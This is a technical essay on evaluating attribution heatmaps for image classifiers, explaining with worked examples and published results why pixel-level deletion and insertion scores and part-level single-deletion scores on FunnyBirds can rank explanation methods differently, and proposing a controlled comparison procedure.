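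In 100 photographs of chihuahuas, the regions that most influenced VGG16 were all in the face, and the eyes ranked first. Six heatmap methods largely agreed on the ranking of regions. Hinns and Martens warn that this agreement can be misleading because their diagrams use absolute aggregation. Regions that the segmenter often misses rank low for every heatmap method, so some of the agreement comes from the segmenter. They therefore also print each region's relative rank and the number of photographs in which it appeared.

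Naming the regions keeps a watermark in one row of the table even if it appears in different corners of different images, whereas clustering heatmaps by position would probably split it into several groups. In the zebra experiment, the watermark's average attribution was 0.0135, compared with 0.0051 for the mane, the next-highest region.

The tables can also show when a network relies on the background. Hinns and Martens used a dataset in which the training photographs show each action in a typical setting, such as climbing on a rock wall. They trained one network on these photographs and another on a more varied set, then made tables for climbing, diving and fishing. The person performing the action was the most influential region in only one of the six tables. The second network gave the person more weight than the first did for all three actions, but still relied heavily on the surroundings.

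The tables are only as faithful as the heatmaps they are computed from. Averaging over 100 photographs reduces random noise, but if a method always gives edges high scores, regions with many edges will still rank highest. An evaluator can check the top-ranked region by removing it from all the photographs and measuring the average logit drop. This is relatively easy for a watermark, since it usually lies on a plain background and the classifier was trained on many photographs without one.

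## Why the two kinds of score can disagree

A heatmap can score well on pixel deletion and badly on single deletion, or the reverse, even if the evaluator runs both tests correctly. The tests alter the photograph differently and use different information from the heatmap. Some disagreements arise because large parts collect more attribution. The small invented cases below isolate the other causes.

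### Order against amount

In a deletion test, the heatmap only determines which pixel goes next, so the order of its values matters but their size doesn't. A part's importance is a sum, so size does matter there. Suppose that a goldfinch's beak and tail cover ten pixels each:

| Part | Pixel values | Sum | Sum after squaring every value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | One at 0.9, nine at 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
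| Tail | Ten at 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |

Squaring leaves the pixels in the same order: the bright beak pixel, then the ten tail pixels, then the nine dim beak pixels. The classifier therefore receives the same series of altered images, and the deletion and insertion scores don't change. But the part with the larger sum changes from the tail to the beak. If removing the tail lowers the logit by 2.0 and removing the beak lowers it by 1.8, the single deletion score (SD) for these two parts falls from 1 to 0.

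Deletion correctly scores the two maps as equally good guides to which pixel to inspect first. That score can't support the claim that the tail contributed more than the beak. SD does test that claim, but it uses only the order of the part sums. A map with sums of 50 for the tail and 10 for the beak gets the same SD as one with 11 and 10, so a good SD doesn't show that one part was five times as important as another.

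Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, showed the same effect on a real heatmap of a bird. They multiplied its values by increasingly large factors and applied a softmax each time, which concentrated the attribution in fewer and fewer places. The four maps looked quite different but had identical deletion and insertion scores. Myana and colleagues add that noise doesn't change such scores either, as long as it leaves the order of the pixels the same.

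Gomez and colleagues proposed the deletion correlation to test the amounts of attribution. The evaluator removes areas in the usual order, then calculates the linear correlation between each area's attribution and the fall in the class score when that area is removed. They tested six heatmap methods with a ResNet-50 on photographs of birds. RISE had the highest correlation, 0.57, while the others ranged from 0.31 to 0.36, but RISE came fourth on the ordinary deletion score.

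The corresponding correlation for insertion was slightly negative for all six methods, between −0.12 and −0.04. Gomez and colleagues don't consider this a failure of the methods, because they weren't designed to give proportional values. They also acknowledge that the altered images may distort the correlations.

A linear correlation is a fairly lenient test of proportions. If four areas cause drops of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a heatmap with values of 16, 9, 4 and 1 still has a correlation of 0.98, although it makes the most important area look 16 times as important as the least important one. Adding the same constant to every value changes the ratios but not the correlation. An evaluator who wants to report that one part mattered twice as much as another should compare the ratios directly.

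### Detail inside a part

Shuffling the attribution among the pixels of a wing leaves the wing's sum unchanged, so it can't affect SD or any other score based on part sums. It can change the deletion score completely. Suppose that a classifier recognises a species by a one-pixel mark on a ten-pixel wing, and that its output is 1 while the mark is visible and 0 once it is gone. If an evaluator removes the wing's pixels one at a time and the mark is the $k$-th to go, the area under the curve is

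$$A = \frac{k - 0.5}{10}$$

A heatmap that ranks the mark first scores 0.05, one that ranks it last scores 0.95, and random shuffles average 0.50. SD is the same for all these heatmaps because removing the wing always removes the mark.

The SD score correctly reflects that the wing mattered, and the deletion score correctly reflects that only one of the maps shows why. This difference matters to anyone who wants to learn the mark or check whether it is a flaw in the photograph. The male downy woodpecker, for example, has a small red spot on its head. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) shows a feature, learned from a network, that focuses on this spot in males and on a different area in females. If a parts list had a single entry for the head, a heatmap on the spot and one on the bird's chin would score equally well.

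Detail within a part doesn't matter if the user only asks which part the classifier relied on. It also matters little when the evidence is spread evenly over the part, as with a plain yellow wing, because removing any half of the part's pixels then removes about half of the evidence.

An evaluator can measure how much pixel-level detail contributes to the deletion score by shuffling the attributions within each part and repeating the test. If the score hardly changes, the part sums already account for most of it. Shuffling small blocks is better than shuffling single pixels, because scattered holes can damage the image more than compact ones and make the original map look better than it is.

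Dividing the parts more finely would make SD sensitive to some of this detail, but only if the heatmap is sharp enough. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations* reports that its learned features covered an average of about 7 of the 15 bird parts in CUB. It attributes this partly to the head, where six of the parts are so close together that a smoothed heatmap easily spreads from one to another.

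### When either of two parts is enough

Suppose a classifier adds 8 to its logit for goldfinch if an image shows the beak, the tail, or both. The wings add 2, and the eyes and feet add nothing, so the complete bird has a logit of 10. Removing only the beak or only the tail leaves the logit at 10, because the other part is still there. Removing both lowers it to 2.

The table below gives the scores of three heatmaps for this classifier. To keep the arithmetic short, the deletion and insertion tests remove or restore whole parts of equal size, and the areas use the logit divided by 10. The tests take parts with equal attribution in the order eyes, feet, beak, tail. For the last two columns, a part is in the important set if it has at least 25% of the attribution, and the classifier keeps its answer while the logit is 5 or more.

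| Attribution | SD | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Important set alone preserves the answer | Removing the important set changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak 4, tail 4, wings 2 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.82 | Yes | Yes |
| Beak 8, wings 2 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 | Yes | No |
| Wings 10 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.42 | No | No |

A different map does best on each of the three numerical scores. SD is highest for the map that highlights only the wings, because the wings are the only part whose removal changes anything. The map that divides the credit between the beak and tail gets an SD of 0.50, no better than chance. In a real network, tiny differences between the drops would break the ties, but the three maps would keep the same order on average.

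The map that highlights the beak and tail scores best on deletion, because the logit collapses only when both are gone. The map that highlights the beak and wings scores best on insertion, because adding those parts restores the full logit in two steps. Each of the three scores reflects something true about the classifier. Removing a single part makes a difference only if that part is the wings, the beak and tail together carry most of the evidence, and the beak alone is nearly enough.

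Only the map that highlights both beak and tail passes the preservation and deletion checks in the last two columns. But FunnyBirds' distractibility score penalises this map, because the beak and the tail each count as unimportant when removed alone. The wings map gets a perfect distractibility score.

How to divide the credit is partly a matter of convention. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) creates this situation in real image classifiers by generating two image features that produce the same output separately and together. The standard there is that a good explanation credits both equally. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) similarly requires that features carrying the same information be interchangeable in importance, and warns that SHAP may credit them unequally unless it samples the features suitably. By this standard, the map that SD ranks last is the best of the three.

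Even equal credit can't show whether either part is enough or both are necessary. With the wings left out, the Shapley value gives the beak and tail 4 units each in the example, and it would do the same if the classifier needed to see both before adding its 8 units. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) makes this point with words in a text classifier. It shows that minimal sufficient subsets can distinguish the two cases. These are sets of features that are enough for the prediction and contain nothing redundant. But a reader who sees only one such set, "beak", can't tell that the tail would also have been enough. A reader who has both kinds of explanation can tell that the beak is enough and that the tail is redundant beside it but still informative.

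The limitation applies to any explanation that gives each part one number to be added up. If the beak gets $b$ and the tail gets $t$, the sums should be 8 for the beak alone, 8 for the tail alone and 8 for both. But for every choice of $b$ and $t$,

$$|b - 8| + |t - 8| + |b + t - 8| \ge 8$$

Sharing the credit equally gives a total error of 8, and so does giving it all to one part. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result for networks that calculate their output by adding one contribution per feature. When the features are correlated, such networks cannot avoid error on some simple functions, and in the paper's calculations this error grows exponentially with the number of features. The paper proposes scoring groups of features instead.

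Photographs also contain this kind of redundancy, though how often is uncertain. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, show a goldfinch photograph in which any one of three regions is enough for a confident prediction. They divided ImageNet photographs into 49 patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of a VGG network's original probability. For about 80% of the images, ten patches or fewer were enough.

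In the paper's widest search, 79% of the images had only one such set when sets couldn't overlap, and 18% had two to five. When sets could share one patch, 31% had two to five. The paper also states that two was the most common number of non-overlapping sets in this search, which contradicts the 79%. The true share of images with more than one set could be higher, because the search added patches in an order suggested by a heatmap and could have missed some sets.

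These figures don't directly measure SD's failures. Two of the sets may lie on the same wing, and a region that is enough for 90% of the probability may still contribute to the logit. Since SD tracks the logit, it can register a drop even when the probability hardly changes. It fails completely only when the logit stops rising, as in the example.

To look for redundancy, an evaluator can remove parts in pairs. If $\Delta_i$ is the logit drop without part $i$ and $\Delta_{ij}$ the drop without both $i$ and $j$, the interaction is

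$$I_{ij} = \Delta_{ij} - \Delta_i - \Delta_j$$

The interaction is zero if the parts contribute separately. In the example, the beak and tail have an interaction of 8 − 0 − 0 = 8, so either can replace the other. If the classifier needed both, the interaction would be 8 − 8 − 8 = −8. SD would then correctly rank both parts at the top. Deletion would give a heatmap that ranked only the beak first the same score as one that ranked both parts first, because removing the beak already removes all 8 units. Insertion would distinguish the two heatmaps, because the 8 units return only when both parts are present.

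Five parts have only ten pairs to test, but testing pairs can miss some effects. If the beak, the tail or the wings could each supply the same 8 units, removing any two of them would change nothing and every pairwise interaction would be zero. The evaluator would have to remove all three to see the effect. When there are too many parts to test every combination, a search like that of Shitole and colleagues can look for sufficient sets. They also arranged the sets in a graph that shows how the probability falls as patches are removed. In a study with 100 participants, those who saw these graphs were significantly better than those who saw heatmaps at choosing which of two partly covered photographs the network would classify more confidently.

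### Evidence outside the list of parts

A classifier may get 6 of its 10 logit units from the thistle, 3 from the beak and 1 from the tail. One heatmap assigns these values. Another assigns 0 to the thistle but matches the first on the beak and tail. If the part list contains only the beak and tail, both heatmaps have an SD of 1.

Deletion distinguishes the two maps. If the three regions are the same size, following the accurate map removes the thistle first and gives a deletion area of 0.33, compared with 0.60 for the map that omits the thistle. Both maps do rank the beak above the tail, as SD indicates, but SD doesn't test whether the bird mattered more than the background. Deletion does test this, but its score doesn't identify the thistle, so somebody still has to look at the map.

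FunnyBirds mostly avoids this problem by design, but Hesse and colleagues still noticed a slight decrease in background independence for the B-cos network. Its background-independence score of 0.87 means that about 13% of the background objects mattered to the network, and its SD doesn't include any information about them. In photographs, the missing evidence may be something nobody thought to list, like the watermark that Boubekki and colleagues found grouped with heads and tails.

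One check is to remove all the listed parts at once. If the logit stays high, either much of the evidence lies elsewhere or the outlines of the holes still reveal the bird. Filling a larger, plainer area around the parts helps distinguish these explanations.

Texture can also spread evidence so widely that no single part is necessary. Suppose a classifier recognises a bird by its feather pattern and needs the pattern on only a third of the plumage. If no part covers more than two thirds, removing any one part barely changes the output, and SD depends on small accidental differences between the drops. In a deletion test, the output stays high until most of the plumage is gone. Many different orders of removal then get similar scores, because the output doesn't depend on where the pattern is. An evaluator could test whether the classifier relies on the pattern by replacing it over the whole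 bird while keeping the bird's shape.

A classifier might rely on a relation between parts, such as whether the tail is longer than the wings, to distinguish two species. Removing either part makes the comparison impossible, so both removals cause large drops. A heatmap that highlights both parts correctly scores well on SD, but a reader may conclude from it that the tail's colour or shape was important. Deletion doesn't reveal the comparison either. A test for it is to change the parts' sizes, since lengthening only the tail should change the answer, while enlarging the tail and wings by the same factor should not. These edits are much easier to make in a rendered scene than in a photograph.

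### When removal itself lowers the score

A heatmap can get a good pixel score because removing its pixels produces unnatural images. Suppose two heatmaps each select 500 pixels of the goldfinch to remove. One selects a compact area on the head, and removing it lowers the classifier's score by 3.0 units through missing evidence and 0.5 through damage to the image. The other selects pixels scattered over the whole bird, and removing them lowers the score by 1.0 unit through missing evidence and 4.0 through damage. The total drops are 3.5 and 5.0, so deletion ranks the scattered map higher, although the head map identified three times as much evidence.

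Gomez and colleagues looked for signs of such damage by plotting a ResNet-50's internal representations of 100 bird photographs during deletion and insertion, alongside those of 500 intact photographs. Once 40% of an image was black, its representation lay far from the intact ones. The representations of blurred images also moved away, but less far. The plot reduces many dimensions to two, which can distort distances, so it is better evidence that the images became unusual than of how much this changed the scores.

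Damage to the image can also make a score too favourable by leaving a recognisable shape. When Boubekki and colleagues hid the bird first, its silhouette kept the network's output high. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) explains why this also affects insertion. Restoring the $k$ most relevant of $d$ pixels on a blank canvas produces the same image as removing the $d - k$ least relevant ones, if both tests use the same fill. An insertion test on a blank canvas could therefore reward a heatmap for ranking the background first and the bird last. A part score would probably expose such a heatmap, because the heatmap places too little attribution on the bird to rank its parts.

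Deletion and insertion scores accurately measure how the network responds to the altered images, but not all of that response reflects what mattered in the intact photograph. Single deletion (SD) largely avoids this problem on FunnyBirds, but not in ordinary photographs, where the pixels that replace a removed beak can also mislead the classifier.

A useful control is to remove pixels from the goldfinch photograph using another photograph's heatmap. The resulting holes are about as scattered as those made with the goldfinch's own heatmap, but they have little to do with the evidence in this image. If they lower the classifier's output almost as much, then much of the deletion score comes from damage to the image rather than loss of evidence.

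An evaluator who finds that a pixel score and a part score disagree can use the following table to narrow down the cause:

| Cause | Pixel deletion and insertion | Single deletion of parts | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order against amount | Register the order of pixels; miss the size of their values | Registers which part has the larger sum; misses how much larger it is | Square all positive values and see whether the parts change order |
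| Detail inside a part | Register which pixels matter; miss the part's total | Registers the part's total; misses where the evidence lies within it | Shuffle blocks of attribution within each part and repeat deletion |
| Either part is enough | Deletion registers the loss of both and insertion the effect of one; each misses the other fact | Registers that neither is necessary; misses their joint effect | Remove pairs and larger sets of parts |
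| Both parts are necessary | Deletion registers the first loss and misses the need for the other part; insertion registers that need | Registers both parts; misses that they work only together | Look for a negative interaction |
| Background evidence | Register its effect; miss what it is | Registers only the listed parts; misses the background | Remove all listed parts together |
| Texture over the body | Register a late fall; miss that location is unimportant | Registers little or no drop for each part; misses the shared pattern | Replace the texture everywhere and keep the shape |
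| Relations between parts | Register the loss of either part; miss the comparison | Registers both parts; misses the comparison | Resize one part, then both |
| Unnatural images | Register evidence and damage together; miss the difference | Has the same problem in photographs, but much less on FunnyBirds | Borrow another heatmap's holes, and try another fill |

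## What happens when the same methods are scored both ways

Few papers publish both a pixel-level and a part-level score for the same explanation methods. Three recent ones do, but each introduces its own method, which ranks at or near the top on both. None reports how well the two rankings agree, so the rank correlations below are calculated from the published scores, mostly for only six methods. With six methods, a correlation of 0.77 or more would arise by chance about one time in twenty, because 37 of the 720 possible rankings have a correlation that high with any given ranking.

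### SmoothGrad, last on insertion and first on single deletion

Myana and colleagues proposed Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG). Like Integrated Gradients, it follows a path from a black image to the photograph. At each step, it divides the change in the output among the pixels, giving more to those with larger squared gradients. A temperature setting controls how strongly the attribution concentrates on a few pixels.

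They compared ERIG with SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and three variants of the latter. IDGI weights pixels directly by their squared gradients, Blur IG follows a path from a blurred copy to the sharp photograph, and Guided IG chooses a path that avoids steep gradients. Higher is better in every column:

| Method | Insertion, ViT-Base, ImageNet | SD, ViT-B, FunnyBirds | Insertion, ResNet-101, ImageNet | SD, ResNet-50, FunnyBirds |
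|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERIG | 0.693 | 0.766 | 0.489 | 0.608 |
| IDGI | 0.692 | 0.664 | 0.492 | 0.615 |
| Blur IG | 0.569 | 0.668 | 0.310 | 0.440 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.535 | 0.650 | 0.395 | 0.590 |
| Guided IG | 0.493 | 0.663 | 0.381 | 0.437 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.367 | 0.780 | 0.183 | 0.545 |

The insertion and single deletion (SD) rankings have a correlation of 0.77 for the two ResNets and 0.03 for the two transformers, the latter being about what unrelated rankings would give.

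SmoothGrad causes nearly all of the disagreement on the transformers. The correlation for the other five methods is 0.80. SmoothGrad had the lowest insertion score on all eleven networks that Myana and colleagues tested with photographs, six on ImageNet and five on pictures of cats and dogs. But it had the highest SD on two of the three FunnyBirds networks, ViT-B and VGG16.

Part size may explain some of this. On ViT-Base, SmoothGrad overlapped with outlined objects almost as well as ERIG did, and much better than the other four methods. This suggests that its attribution covers much of the object, which favours large parts. The results include no area-only baseline, so they can't show how much SmoothGrad benefits from this.

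The correlation of 0.03 on ViT-B is also imprecise. Four of the six SD scores lie between 0.650 and 0.668, and the top two are 0.014 apart. When Hesse and colleagues retrained their networks, SD changed by up to 0.031. If methods with scores this close could swap ranks, the correlation could be anywhere from −0.43 to 0.43. The same allowance for the ResNets gives a range of 0.54 to 0.83. The two rankings therefore probably agree better on the ResNets, but the second decimal place is not very meaningful.

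The part scores also disagree with each other. On ViT-B, SD and completeness have a correlation of only 0.09, although both use the same heatmaps, birds and network. Completeness and contrastivity, however, rank the six methods in exactly the same order. ImageNet insertion correlates more strongly with completeness (0.60) than SD does.

Some of the agreement may come from tests that measure similar things. Insertion tests whether the highest-ranked pixels are enough for the prediction, and the preservation check does the same for parts. The two have a correlation of 0.66 on the transformers, and pixel deletion and the deletion check have a correlation of 0.60. SD instead measures how much each part matters on its own, including the parts that hardly matter.

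### ConEx and the methods left out of its comparison

In their paper on ConEx, Elisha and colleagues reported much closer agreement. They tested nine methods on ImageNet and took ConEx and the five best of the others to FunnyBirds. These included Score-CAM and AblationCAM, two relatives of Grad-CAM that don't use gradients. The scores below are for ResNet-50, with separate weights for each dataset:

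| Method | Insertion | Deletion (lower is better) | Correctness (SD) | Completeness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 59.1 | 8.5 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Iterated Integrated Attributions | 58.0 | 9.5 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Score-CAM | 56.9 | 12.0 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| AblationCAM | 56.3 | 12.4 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Grad-CAM | 54.8 | 12.7 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| RISE | 54.0 | 13.3 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

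Insertion and deletion rank these six methods identically. Both correlate at 0.83 with correctness and with completeness, and perfectly with contrastivity. Only AblationCAM changes position relative to the others, moving from fourth on insertion and deletion to second on correctness and completeness.

The selection of methods makes the agreement look stronger. Integrated Gradients came eighth of nine on insertion but third on deletion, and Elisha and colleagues left it out of the FunnyBirds test. Hesse and colleagues had already tested it on FunnyBirds with the same ResNet-50, and its correctness score (SD) was 0.59. Adding that score lowers the correlation between insertion and correctness from 0.83 to 0.56. With deletion in place of insertion, the correlation is 0.77.

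The omission of Integrated Gradients also affects the claim that ConEx achieves state-of-the-art results on FunnyBirds. In the 2023 tests, Integrated Gradients scored 0.86 on completeness and 0.98 on contrastivity, both higher than ConEx. It averaged 0.81 over the three properties, compared with 0.78 for ConEx, although ConEx has the higher SD score. Comparing scores from separate papers is risky, but both papers used the network that Hesse and colleagues provide.

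ConEx also had an advantage that the other methods lacked, because Elisha and colleagues gave it the five bird parts as its concepts. It weights the map for each concept $k$ by the relative fall in the class probability when the concept's region is blacked out:

$$w_k = \frac{p_c(x) - p_c(x \setminus k)}{p_c(x) + \epsilon}$$

Here $p_c(x)$ is the probability for the photograph $x$, $x \setminus k$ is the photograph without the region, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. This is close to what SD measures, so a high SD is unsurprising. It is more surprising that ConEx reached only 0.64, an average correlation of 0.28 between its part importances and the logit drops. ConEx locates the regions itself, covers them with black and tracks the probability, while the benchmark re-renders the bird and tracks the logit. Any of these differences could have weakened the match.

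The pixel ranking in this paper is stable. On insertion, the nine methods keep the same order across all nine combinations of three convolutional networks and three datasets. Elisha and colleagues also tried several replacements for the removed pixels and report that the differences between methods varied by less than 2%. Other studies have found much larger effects. In the ERIG experiments, changing only the network from ResNet-101 to ViT-Base lowered the correlation between insertion rankings to 0.77.

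### A pixel score that uses amounts

*OMENN* (Wróbel, Janusz and colleagues, 2024) uses both FunnyBirds and a pixel-level score that, unlike deletion, takes into account the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. The evaluator sets random groups of pixels to zero and measures the linear correlation between the resulting outputs and the attributions. The OMENN method rewrites the network's calculation for one image as a linear formula whose contributions add up to the logit.

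OMENN came first on both tests with ViT-B/16. On FunnyBirds it was narrowly ahead of Chefer LRP. The pixel scores on ImageNet were:

| Method | Correlation on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| OMENN | 0.053 ± 0.017 |
| Plain gradients | 0.032 ± 0.008 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.025 ± 0.006 |
| Chefer LRP | 0.022 ± 0.008 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.017 ± 0.009 |
| Random heatmap | −0.004 ± 0.004 |

Chefer LRP falls from second place on FunnyBirds to fourth here, but the intervals for the four methods below OMENN overlap, so their order is uncertain. Even OMENN's correlation is very low. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that the two kinds of score conflict.

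OMENN's success is also hard to interpret, because Wróbel and colleagues alter its exact contributions before scoring them. They discard the negative ones, remove outliers and smooth the map. These steps can change the ranking of both pixels and parts, so a fair comparison would apply them to every method.

### RISE against Grad-CAM

An older comparison seems to show a clear reversal between RISE and Grad-CAM. Tursun and colleagues give insertion scores of 0.67 for RISE and 0.61 for Grad-CAM, without naming the network. On PQAH, which measures how well a heatmap covers annotated parts, Grad-CAM had a higher median than RISE (0.61 versus 0.52) for ResNet-50 on PartImageNet. In the same test, the median was 0.63 for Score-CAM and 0.37 for Guided Backpropagation.

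PQAH doesn't remove anything from the image, so this comparison changes the reference answer as well as the unit. Part scores that do measure the model's response give a different picture:

| Test | RISE | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion, quoted by Tursun and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Insertion on ImageNet, ResNet-50, Elisha and colleagues | 0.540 | 0.548 |
| PQAH, ResNet-50 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
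| SD, ResNet-50, Hesse and colleagues | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| SD, ResNet-50, Elisha and colleagues | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| SD, ViT-B/16, Hesse and colleagues | 0.79 | 0.70 |

RISE clearly beats Grad-CAM on SD for the transformer, but the two are nearly equal for ResNet-50. Their order on insertion also differs between papers. The apparent reversal is therefore probably due more to PQAH rewarding broad coverage of the object than to its use of parts.

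Refinement with SESS may also have raised Grad-CAM's scores. Its PQAH quartiles are identical to those in Tursun and colleagues' comparison of networks, which used SESS-refined heatmaps. They don't say whether they refined the RISE heatmaps too. The order of the methods also varied by class, and RISE had the highest part scores for aeroplanes.

Coverage and deletion scores can differ widely for the same method. Guided Backpropagation came last on PQAH, a coverage score, but had the best deletion score in the user study by Kares and colleagues. The thin edges in its maps cover little of a part's area, but removing them can still lower the classifier's output quickly.

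### Absolute values of Integrated Gradients

Pixel-level and part-level results also appear to conflict on the use of absolute values. Absolute values had helped in earlier pixel-level tests, but in 2023, taking absolute values of Integrated Gradients lowered its overall FunnyBirds score by 0.01 to 0.06, depending on the network.

Most of the loss came from contrastivity, which compares heatmaps for two classes. Ordinary deletion and insertion follow a single class, so they can't measure it.

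Pixel-level tests don't consistently favour absolute values either. In Hesse and colleagues' 2024 ImageNet study, the better choice for Integrated Gradients depended on whether they updated the heatmap during deletion. The 2023 finding is therefore weak evidence that pixel-level and part-level evaluations generally conflict.

### What else changes with the unit

All of these comparisons change several things besides the unit. Myana and colleagues used photographs and networks with ordinary ImageNet training for the pixel scores, but cartoon birds and networks trained on birds with missing parts for the part scores. The ResNets used for the two kinds of score also have different numbers of layers. Insertion restores many pixels one after another and tracks the model's confidence, while SD removes one part at a time and tracks the logit.

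Their tables do allow some of these changes to be examined separately. The rank correlations below are for the same six methods:

| Scores compared | What changes | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion and deletion, ViT-Base, ImageNet | Type of pixel test | 0.94 |
| Insertion on ImageNet and on pet photographs, ViT-B | Photographs and model weights | 0.71 |
| SD and completeness, ViT-B, FunnyBirds | Type of part test | 0.09 |
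| SD for ResNet-50 and for ViT-B, FunnyBirds | Network | 0.09 |
| Insertion on ImageNet and SD on FunnyBirds, ViT-B | Images, weights, removal method, type of test and unit | 0.03 |

Changing only the network, with the same birds and the same part score, reorders the methods almost as much as changing everything, as in the last row. Near-ties between methods add noise to all of these figures. Even so, the 0.03 can't be used to estimate how much the unit matters, since other changes can produce a value that low when the unit stays the same.

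Some experiments hold more of these factors constant. In 2024, Hesse and colleagues used nearly the same formula for square patches as SD uses for parts, and in both cases they trained the networks on images with patches or parts missing. However, the patches came from photographs, while the parts came from synthetic birds.

The ConEx paper includes a comparison on one network and one dataset. Elisha and colleagues built versions of ConEx that construct concept vectors in the manner of three earlier methods, ACE, ICE and MCD, and scored the resulting heatmaps by pixel. Separately, they scored the original methods by covering or revealing image segments. Both tests used ResNet-50 and ImageNet:

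| Source of the concepts | Pixel insertion | Segment insertion | Pixel deletion | Segment deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 59.2 | 51.2 | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| MCD | 58.2 | 48.2 | 10.2 | 9.6 |
| ICE | 57.9 | 43.7 | 9.8 | 11.3 |
| ACE | 57.5 | 44.9 | 9.6 | 10.8 |

The correlation between pixel and segment rankings is 0.80 for insertion and 0.40 for deletion. MCD ranks last of the four methods on pixel deletion but second on segment deletion. With only four methods, one in six random orders would give a correlation of at least 0.80. The two tests also score different explanations on different selections of images, and the segments may not be nameable parts. This comparison is still fairer than one between ImageNet and FunnyBirds.

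### How to run a controlled comparison

FunnyBirds is the most suitable dataset for isolating the effect of the unit, because the evaluator can remove a part cleanly and can also cover any other area of the same image. The following procedure keeps the network and heatmaps fixed while changing what is removed:

1. Choose one architecture and train it in two ways, five times each with different random starting weights. One version sees only intact birds. The other also sees birds with random parts removed and images with random areas covered, with labels that include every species the visible parts fit.

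2. Compute one heatmap for each image, explanation method and trained network. Save the original signed values and use the same heatmaps in all later steps.

3. Measure the logit drop for each of four kinds of removal. Render the bird without each part in turn, cover a box around each part, cover boxes of the same sizes at random places on the bird, and cover each of 16 square patches. Use one box size per part for all species, so that the size doesn't reveal the class.

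4. Score every kind of removal with the same formula, by summing the heatmap over each removed region and correlating the sums with the logit drops. Run ordinary pixel deletion and insertion on the same networks as well.

5. Score a random heatmap and a uniform one in the same way, as baselines for chance and for region size.

6. For scores that need a list of important parts, repeat the calculation with thresholds from 1 to 50% of the total attribution, the range that Myana and colleagues describe. Publish the whole curve. If a single threshold is necessary, choose it on half of the images and report the results for the other half.

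7. Draw 500 images at random with replacement, recalculate all the scores and rank correlations, and repeat this at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval. Report the variation between the five training runs separately.

The removals in step 3 are chosen so that comparisons between them change as little as possible:

| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Parts rendered away and parts covered by boxes | Effect of the removal method |
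| Boxes around parts and boxes at random places | Effect of using nameable parts, with the same number and size of regions |
| Random boxes and square patches | Effect of the number, size and position of regions |
| Single patches and ordinary pixel deletion | Effect of the type of test and of very small units |
| Any of these on the two versions of the network | Effect of training on altered images |

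The most important comparison is between boxes around parts and boxes at random places. If the methods rank differently on these, the boundaries of the parts matter for the evaluation. If the rankings are similar for both kinds of box but differ between the two versions of the network, domain shift is the more likely cause of the disagreements in published results. The boxes inevitably cover some of the bird around each part, so the procedure also includes the cleanly rendered removals.

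Most of this requires little computation. Step 3 takes 32 runs of the network per bird, including one on the intact image, or 16,000 for the 500 test images. The logit drops don't depend on the heatmaps, so they can be reused for every explanation method, but pixel deletion and insertion need new runs for each method. With 224 steps per curve, 15 methods would take about 3.4 million runs for each trained network, so an evaluator may prefer larger steps.

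Including more than six methods would make the result much more informative. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant with six methods, but only about 0.45 with 20. The methods should also be of different types, because six variants of Integrated Gradients could agree for reasons that don't apply to Grad-CAM or RISE.

The evaluator should also calculate how closely each score's rankings agree across the five training runs. If SD rankings from two runs have a correlation of only 0.80, a correlation of 0.75 between part and pixel rankings is little evidence that the choice of parts or pixels affects the ranking. If each score's rankings are nearly identical across runs, the same 0.75 would suggest a real difference.
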